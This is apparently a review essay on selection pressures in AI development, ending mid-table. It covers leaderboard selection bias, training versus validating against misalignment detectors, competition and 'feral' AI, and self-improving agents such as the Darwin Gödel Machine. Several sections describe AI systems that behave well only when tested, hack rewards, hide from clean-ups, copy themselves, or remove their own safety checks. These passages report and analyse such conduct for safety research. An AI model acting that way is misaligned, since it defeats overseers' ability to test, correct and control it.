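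Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperators also rank higher because a model that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, which makes it likely to be in the better row of the table. A new defector gets one good score and then falls behind the established cooperators, which makes it hard for defection to spread. To separate the two explanations, they used a different outer loop that adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon is enough by itself to produce cooperation.

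Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. On its own, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last action mostly receives 0 for repeated cooperation and −1/2 for repeated defection, so it can miss the immediate advantage of defecting. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed by cooperating. These failures depended on a specially chosen start that gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting and doing badly. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

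### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in that type. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click.

Twenty matched trials compared 20 networks that trained separately with 20 that also went through population-based training. In population-based training, the least accurate networks received copies of the most accurate networks' weights every ten steps, while all settings stayed the same. The copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

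A more accurate recommender might cause greater change in its audience just because it is better at finding what people like, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with greater change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change below that. Their explanation is that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

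The simulation is much weaker evidence about real news sites than about learning algorithms. Its designers built in the rule that recommendations change users, and the result held only when the audience began evenly mixed and its make-up could change faster than individual interests. The simulation does show that an outer loop can amplify such an effect even when it ranks models only by accuracy, a seemingly harmless measure.

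Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Each model moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a model that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever model arrives next. Cooperators then no longer outscore their rivals in the ranking. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. With only ten models and one-step intervals, though, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

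In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in the audience. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site diverged, so the best recommendations for one audience no longer suited another. A company that rotated its candidate models among groups of real users could have the same problem.

### Choosing on a noisy score

Even without any such incentive, picking the best of several scores gives a misleading result. Suppose a developer has ten candidates whose true quality varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A test measures each one with an independent random error, also with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and both follow a normal distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

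$$1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$$

Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error. The winner's expected true quality is therefore half its expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{1}{1+1} \times \text{score}, \qquad \frac{2.18}{2} \approx 1.09$$

The developer still gains from the comparison, since a random candidate would have an expected quality of 0. But the winning score is, on average, twice the model's actual quality. Testing more candidates widens this gap. The best of 100 scores about 3.55 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.77. Averaging four independent tests of each candidate narrows the gap, so that the best of ten scores about 1.72 on average and has an expected quality of about 1.38.

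Singh and colleagues found this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also proved that, on average, the best of several varying scores is higher than the score of a single entry. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the results from the identical copies are strong evidence regardless of who submitted them.

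"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit private entries, for instance to three at a time. A developer choosing among its own candidates can more simply test the winner again on new questions. In the example with ten candidates, the winner's expected score on the new test is 1.09.

A second test corrects only for luck. Suppose the extra 1.09 in the winner's score comes from a lasting trait that testers like but that doesn't help users, such as flattery. By the same calculation, the winner is on average 1.09 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. It will do well again on the second test and keep flattering people after release. More user trials of GPT-4o's sycophantic update would probably not have exposed the problem. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues trained models on Arena data, the win rate on a closely related test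 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

### Repeated selection on an imperfect test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when developers repeatedly select among candidate models over many generations. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a signal, which affects the model's test score, and a true value, which may be good or bad for the world. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the score but has a negative value, even though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

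If the correlation between signal and value is $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This share is 25% for a test with no relation to value and about 10% for a test with a correlation of 0.8. After selection with the unrelated test, the share rose to about 35%. With a perfect test, it fell to zero. Better tests therefore helped a great deal, but the strength of selection made little difference in the simplest version.

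Another version started with 10% of beliefs drawn from a deceptive group and ended with about 32% deceptive beliefs. The actual rise was probably smaller, because some beliefs drawn from the other groups also met the definition of deceptive at the start. Eicher then added mutation, which randomly swaps in new beliefs, much as fine-tuning might alter a model. With mutation, strong selection raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value was slightly lower than under weak selection.

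Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, which a company might be reluctant to accept. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left scores about the same. The experiment didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it can't show whether all three were necessary. The beliefs are abstract numbers, and their starting distribution largely determines how serious the problem looks.

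### Holding a test back or training on it

A developer with a good test for bad behaviour can use it to choose among finished models, or can train models to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post by Matt MacDermott, argues that these have very different effects. Imagine that only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models separately and discards each one that fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the first model to pass is aligned:

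$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1$$

The chance of an aligned model rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead rewards models for passing, and a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training would probably make that change without altering the model's aims. The chance would then stay at about 10%.

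Discarding models that fail the test means more training runs. In this example only 18% of runs pass, so the developer needs between five and six on average to get one that passes. The benefit depends on how much more likely aligned models are to pass and on how common they are. If 1% of runs produce an aligned model and such models are twice as likely to pass as others, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises only to about 2%.

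The argument also assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, developers often change a few settings and repeat the same basic method, so if one run fails, the next is more likely to fail too. They also use earlier test results to decide what to try next. This brings information from the test into training, and choosing among models starts to resemble training on the test. MacDermott acknowledges that developers can overfit to a test in this way, but considers it a much smaller problem than when they train on the test directly.

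*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that holding a test back isn't always better. Training on the test makes it less informative but may produce more aligned models. Suppose that using it early in training, before a model is capable enough to cheat, raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass. The test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but 60% is better than 50%, and the developer would need only one run. The reply also suggests using good tests on trial runs to learn which training methods to abandon, instead of drawing repeatedly from the same list.

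### When passing the test becomes an advantage

Mallen and Shlegeris describe an important addition to their behavioral selection model, developer iteration, in which developers test a model, decide whether to release it, and change the training if they dislike the results. This can counteract the pressure from reward. Suppose training rewards the coding assistant for skipping permission checks, but the vendor rejects any checkpoint that skips one in a separate test. An assistant that always skips the check earns a high reward but fails the test, while training weakens the habit of always asking for permission, which would pass.

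Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A dedicated reward-seeker, meaning a model that cares only about reward, should accept even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it. The model has to believe the offer, and it may learn to distrust such offers if developers train on the results.

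But an assistant that skips the check in training and asks for permission in the test satisfies both pressures. Schemers have a reason to behave this way because most of their goals depend on being in use. So do influence-seekers, which Redwood Research describes as trying to keep their influence over the AI's behaviour even when that means less immediate reward. Developer testing could therefore remove the most noticeable kinds of misalignment and leave those that are harder to find.

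Suppose 50% of a vendor's possible candidate models respect permissions, 45% violate them openly, and 5% violate them only when nobody is testing. The test passes 90% of the models that respect permissions, 10% of the open violators, and 90% of those that violate permissions only outside testing.

| | Before testing | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects permissions | 50% | 83% | 90% |
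| Violates them openly | 45% | 8% | 1% |
| Violates them only when untested | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The tests make a good outcome much more likely. But after two tests, nine in ten of the remaining bad candidates are of the concealed kind, and a third test of the same type would hardly reduce the ratio of bad candidates to good ones.

How common such candidates are is uncertain, but in November 2026 Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt reported on the Redwood Research blog that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, seem to hack rewards because this increases their score. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking includes the graders of pre-release tests, so a model that seeks reward in this sense might adjust its behaviour to a safety test as readily as to training. This would help it pass any test in which it could work out what the grader rewarded, and it wouldn't need a schemer's long-term goals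 to do so.

The danger grows when developers respond to a failed test by changing the training until the model passes. The changes might teach the model to behave well in general, or only to recognise tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to some extent a case of the second. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because other changes to training can also make a model better at spotting tests. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers investigate why a change improved the results before relying on it. That takes time, and a developer that keeps finding misalignment may have to choose between releasing a visibly flawed model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind its competitors.

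## Selection by markets, users and copying

In population-level selection, the make-up of a population of AI systems changes because people use, copy or build on some systems more than others. For example, a vendor can reject every candidate model that skips permission checks and still lose customers to a rival whose model skips them. Since 2023, writers have argued over whether population-level selection amounts to natural selection, and whether that would be dangerous.

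The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals in a population must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists languages, car designs and computer programs among the things that meet them.

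An appendix to that paper gives a stricter version, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must be part of why some variants leave more descendants. Suppose assistants that skip permission checks are also cheaper, and customers choose them for the price. Skipping checks will spread, but only because it comes with a low price. A vendor could restore the checks without losing customers if it kept the price the same.

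### What counts as a copy

AI systems are usually harder to count than animals because the individual could be a model family, a version of it or a single running copy. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an individual, which they call an AI instance, as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several instances. A lineage consists of instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as those of one model family or one training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances it causes its lineage to have in the next cycle.

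Under this definition, a fine-tuned model has no individuals if nobody runs it and many if it is popular. If an update makes an assistant use twice the computing power for the same work, its lineage doubles in size even if it gains no users. Someone who counts published models instead would record one new descendant for each fine-tuned model, regardless of how many users it has. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they can give different answers about which lineage is more successful.

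Hendrycks argues that inheritance doesn't require reproduction, since a new model can resemble an old one because its developer imitated the old one or reused its data. If rivals notice that customers like an assistant that doesn't ask, they can train their own assistants to stop asking. The habit then spreads to model families that share no weights with the original.

### Separating selection from updates

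Customers move between models while developers keep changing the models. The Price equation separates these two effects. Soubki and colleagues applied it to the outputs of one model during training, but it usually describes a population. Biologists have used it to study problems such as vaccine escape. Harris (2026) derives the population version in a few steps in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

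Let $x_i$ be the share of family $i$ in the population and $z_i$ the percentage of tasks in which it takes a shortcut. Let $w_i$ be its fitness relative to the average, so that a family with $w_i = 2$ leaves twice as many copies as the average family of the same size. After copying, its share is $x_i w_i$. If updates have meanwhile changed its shortcut rate to $z_i'$, the new average is $\sum_i x_i w_i z_i'$. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

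$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \sum_i x_i w_i\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The covariance is now the effect of selection between families, and the sum is the effect of change within them, with each family weighted by its share after copying.

If two equally common families use a shortcut in 2% and 6% of tasks, the average is 4%. If users then make three times as many copies of the second family as of the first, the second family's relative fitness is 1.5 and the first's is 0.5. The second family's share grows from a half to three quarters, and the average rises to 5% even though neither family's behavior has changed.

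Now suppose updates also cut the second family's rate to 4%.

| | First family | Second family | Average shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% of copies, rate 2% | 50% of copies, rate 6% | 4% |
| After copying | 25% of copies, rate 2% | 75% of copies, rate 6% | 5% |
| After copying and updates | 25% of copies, rate 2% | 75% of copies, rate 4% | 3.5% |

Selection adds 1 percentage point and updates subtract $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, so the average falls from 4% to 3.5% even though the market favors careless assistants. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that it favors careful ones. If the updates stopped and the copying continued at the same rates, the average would rise to 3.8% after one more round.

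The split depends on what counts as a family. Suppose the second family consisted of two equally common versions, with rates of 4% and 8%, and every user of the worse version moved to the better one. The average would again end at 3.5%. An analyst who tracked families would record +1 percentage point from selection and −1.5 from change within families, while one who tracked versions would record −0.5 from selection and nothing else, because no version changed.

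The equation also can't show why some families leave more copies. It would give the same +1 if customers had chosen the second family for its low price. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the equation as simply a notation for change in an average. Because it applies to any population, a result about one population doesn't carry over to another. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to lineages of whole trained models, but warns that this doesn't imply a single training run obeys it.

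Applying the equation to fitness itself gives Fisher's theorem. If nothing changes within families, average fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean. In the example, the families leave copies at rates of 1 and 3, so the average rises from 2 to 2.5. The theorem guarantees improvement only in success at leaving copies. Harris shows that even this guarantee no longer holds when descendants can differ a great deal from their parents.

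### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applies the conditions for natural selection to AI. He argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The argument describes changes that can happen without the AI wanting them. It imagines companies handing more and more work to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. At first they check its decisions, but after months without a problem they drop the checks to save money, and companies that keep them fall behind. Agents under looser rules also do better. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option of an agent told never to break it, and some extra ones. Systems that are hard to remove also last longer, since a company is more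 likely to replace an AI that is simple to switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which are more capable and much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property for performance. But it doesn't show that competition favours systems that protect themselves or deceive people, which the argument also requires.

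Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He counts an AI that puts people out of work by automating their jobs. The second premise is easy to accept in this sense, since anything that wins a competition for copies meets the definition. But the frightening conclusion is about a much narrower group, systems that deceive people and resist control. Hendrycks says in an appendix that seeking power and preserving oneself can sometimes reduce fitness.

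Although people choose which AI systems to build and buy, Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection because people who must stay competitive don't choose freely. For example, a vendor that would prefer to keep permission checks may remove them to survive in the market. The argument therefore holds only if competition is strong enough to override people's preferences and the traits that win under that pressure are the harmful ones.

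### Dogs, aircraft and degrees of Darwinism

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, since they vary, their puppies resemble them, and some leave more offspring than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. AI development may satisfy the minimal conditions, but his prediction that AI will be selfish comes from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses.

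They also argue, following Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small undirected changes accumulate, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and success depends on an individual's own features. AI development fits this description poorly because engineers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow from their competitors, and people decide what to release.

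They prefer the comparison with domestication, which they define as human control of reproduction. A domesticated AI system can still be very dangerous, for example if an army bred it for lethality. But its traits would reflect what the army wanted, and most buyers presumably want something obedient.

Boudry and Friederich dispute the claim that markets undermine this control by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security, led to costly settlements and helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers don't fully understand how it works.

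Another difference, at least as important, is that passengers can't miss a crash, but users may overlook a fault in an AI system or even like it, as GPT-4o's trial users seemed to like its sycophantic update. Domestication favours safer systems only if the people choosing them can recognise a harmful trait and have a reason to reject it.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes its conclusion. A Darwinian version of the objection would require deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

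But deception can spread without a selfish ancestor. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, so they control all the copying. If misleading the evaluators makes a program more successful than its ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception, whatever the program's goals. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This would make flattery useless, though a program could still gain by exploiting a flaw in the task's scoring.

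Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's case: if AI systems went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources, selection could produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They disagree with him about whether ordinary commercial competition already works this way.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. An early example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs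 copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates this distinction with the one between domesticated and feral AI. Quillette published a version of his critique in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He accepts that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous but denies that current AI is close to one.

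Müller and his co-authors argued that domestication is a misleading comparison because breeders chose animals for fur or milk, which have little to do with whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. His example is a fair answer to the claim that ability alone creates a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about agents with tools, since a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

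They also argued that control of AI is not centralised. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that medieval farmers weren't centrally organised either. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on one dangerous type if it has many breeders who want different things. That depends on their wishes actually differing. If almost every customer dislikes interruptions, thousands of independent choices will push assistants towards skipping permission checks.

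Some people will also select for bad traits on purpose. A platform may want AI that keeps users engaged, and a criminal may want AI that evades filters. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad intentions and compares it to the tobacco industry's design of addictive cigarettes. That label may be right, but it doesn't change how dangerous the resulting AI is.

If AI did go feral, attempts to remove it could select for copies that are harder to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is good at hiding, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that hide well. After one clean-up, about 5% of the survivors are good at hiding, and after two, about 71%. Boudry agrees that eradication would be hard, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. His optimism about feral AI assumes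 that obedient AI will help the defenders, so it depends on domestication continuing to work for other systems.

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's critique in July 2026, along with a reply from its targets, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare disasters. For example, an assistant that does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 tasks. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes until recently. Breeding does show that selection on behaviour can work, but a widely copied assistant would repeat a rare fault everywhere it was used, whereas a dog with a rare fault could harm only the people near it.

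Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but it shows that AI systems can copy themselves without a human breeder. An ecosystem scenario would also need the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates over many rounds of copying.

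The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says a language model only appears to deceive, because it continues the kinds of text people write and its future once deployed doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. By contrast, a moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't understand them, but its genes spread when the patterns fool a bird.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and call for immediate regulation, and they want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry objects that precaution has often done harm, for instance by delaying nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His case for calm depends on people keeping control of copying and using it well,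 while Müller and colleagues' case for urgency depends on that control being close to failing, for which replication experiments are only partial evidence.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist, how these vary, what determines which variants survive, and how much access the system has to the outside world. The coding assistant from earlier sections already has persistent notes and access to files, but it would still depend on people to spread if it couldn't start new copies or rent its own servers.

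### When selection rewards helping people

Even if an AI lineage depends on people, helping them doesn't automatically give it an advantage over its competitors. If one assistant makes its users richer and they spend more on AI of every kind, rivals that did nothing to help gain just as much. Lo and Zhao ask when helping people would give a lineage that advantage.

In their model each AI instance either provides a service to people, at the cost of a fraction $c$ of its resources, or puts everything into its own replication. They call the first kind of action aligned and the second self-directed. In each generation there is a probability $p$ of a shock, such as a failure in shared weights or infrastructure, that hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore each aligned instance with probability $s$ and each self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If people provide no other rewards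 and $s$ is above one half, selection favours the following share of aligned actions, cut off at 0 and 1:

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

Here $h_A$ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and $h_H$ is people's capacity to restore it. Helping people works like insurance, because a lineage that helps grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a shock. The benefit is smaller if people also rescue instances that didn't help, or if the lineage can recover alone.

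Suppose shocks come in 10% of generations and helping uses 20% of an instance's resources. If people always recognise which instances helped them, and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping half the time. That share falls to 39% if people are right 90% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 74% of the time. At 90% accuracy, a lineage that has a fifth of people's capacity to restore it would help only 16% of the time, and a lineage that has more than about a third of people's capacity would not help at all.

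No one has measured these quantities for real AI systems, so the numbers can't predict how the market will behave. But the model adds a condition to Boudry and Friederich's reassurance. People must be able to tell which systems deserve to be copied, as well as control the copying. Evaluating systems takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefits, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Stricter punishment doesn't solve this problem, because Lo and Zhao find that when evaluators make mistakes and penalties are very high, selection can favour systems that only appear to comply, or that evade control.

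### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on descent among AI models comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and used their listed parents to draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tuned models, and the rest are quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

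To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the short records that list features such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than models paired at random, which is evidence of inheritance. But the researchers used metadata as a stand-in for DNA and did not compare the models' weights or behaviour, so the study can't show whether a habit such as skipping permission checks passes from parent to child.

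Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to be more similar to each other than either is to the parent. In asexual reproduction, a child would be expected to resemble its parent at least as much as it resembles its siblings. Sibling models are more alike because developers change models quickly and in the same directions. Descendants tend to move from several languages to English only, from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and from long documentation to short or automatically generated text.

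Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. In the Price equation, though, a difference between parent and child is change within a lineage. Suppose ten multilingual models each have ten children, and 80 of the 100 children support only English. Multilingual models fall from 100% of the parents to 20% of the children, but selection among the parents contributed nothing because each had the same number of children.

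Some models on Hugging Face have far more descendants than others, so one of the conditions for selection is met. To show that selection favours a trait, researchers would need to find that models with the trait leave more descendants because of it. Download counts can't substitute for this evidence, because a model can be very popular with users and still have few descendants. The most downloaded model in the study detects explicit images, while the one with the most children is FLUX.1-dev.

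### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers.

Users' reactions changed which model stayed in use, so this is more than popularity. If OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because people were attached to its manner, that trait helped keep the model in use, which fits Godfrey-Smith's stricter condition. But this is a single case, and some users may have protested for other reasons, such as relying on the old model for work. The protesters also didn't need to be a majority, because a small group that cares intensely can affect a company's decision more than a large group that would accept either model.

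The episode counts against Boudry's claim that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on its effect on people. GPT-4o's manner helped keep it running, and this didn't require the model to have any wish to survive. But OpenAI controlled the copying throughout, so in the terms of the PNAS paper this was a breeder scenario in which customers put pressure on the breeder.

OpenAI restored an existing model rather than creating a descendant, so GPT-4o's return doesn't show inheritance. Evidence of that would have to come from later models. If OpenAI trained a new model on GPT-4o's conversations, or on ratings from users who preferred its manner, and this made the new model warmer, then the warmth that helped GPT-4o survive would also have passed to a successor.

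## When an AI system improves itself

People made most of the choices described so far, but some AI systems now make some of these choices about themselves. Both developers and critics call this self-improvement, a term that covers anything from correcting a mistake before replying to designing a successor.

### From fixing an answer to changing the improver

Suppose the coding assistant writes a repair, sees it fail a test and corrects it before replying. Gong and colleagues call this local improvement, because the change ends with the task. If the assistant saves the lesson and uses it next week, or a developer fine-tunes the model on it, they call the change persistent system adaptation. Recursive development would begin if the assistant rewrote the routine that decides which lessons to save.

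Changing that routine can do far more damage than saving one bad lesson. Suppose the assistant proposes 100 new skills a month, five of them unsafe, and the routine catches four of the five, so the assistant stores 12 unsafe skills in a year. If the assistant removes the check to save time, it stores 60, and deleting them one by one doesn't restore the check.

Gong and colleagues compare systems on three dimensions:

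- **Persistence** is how long an update keeps its influence, from a single task to later versions of the system.
- **Mutable scope** is what the system can change. This may be only its answer, or it may include its notes, its weights, its evaluator or the updating procedure itself.
- **Loop closure** is how much of the cycle runs without outside help. The cycle includes setting tasks, getting feedback, proposing changes, choosing among them and putting them into effect.

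A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. The scope of these changes is fairly wide, but none of them persist if the operator deletes the new tools afterwards.

Companies and journalists define recursive self-improvement differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, so a chatbot that saves a researcher an hour would count. The Decoder reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for a system that designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this yet. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that people use the term for both extremes. A more useful test is whether the system improves the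 procedure that produces its own later versions, even if people still take part.

### Where real systems fall

SEAL, a method MIT researchers published in 2025, lets a language model write its own training examples and then fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for examples that lead to better test results, so the model also gets better at writing them. People choose the tasks, the reward and the training algorithm.

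Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs rather than its own weights. People state a problem and write an automatic test, language models propose changes to the code, and the system builds on the versions that score well. This is usually a search for a better solution, not self-improvement. But one of AlphaEvolve's programs cut the training time of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on, by about 1%. The system thus improved the process that produces its later versions, although people had to put the program to use.

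The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the modification procedure editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

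Gong and colleagues don't rate individual systems on their dimensions, so the placements below are a matter of judgement.

| System | What persists | What it can change | What people fix | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that corrects its draft | Nothing | The answer | Everything else | Local improvement |
| SEAL | New weights | Its weights, and so its skill at writing training examples | Tasks, reward, training algorithm | Persistent adaptation, partly recursive |
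| AlphaEvolve | The best programs | Programs for a stated problem | The problem and the test | Persistent search, recursive only when its programs improve AI development |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Versions of the agent's code | Its tools, prompts and workflow | The model's weights, the tests, the rule for choosing parents | Partly recursive development |
| Gödel Agent, Hyperagents | Versions of the agent's code | The above, and the modification procedure | The underlying model and the goal | Recursive development |

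### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent. It consisted of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
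3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a child.
4. The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try a further 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

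where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is how many working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks but has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be the next parent. The rule directs effort towards good agents that the search has neglected.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. Its ancestors had learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts and to have another model pick the best. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

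Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The second column of scores comes from a subset of Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
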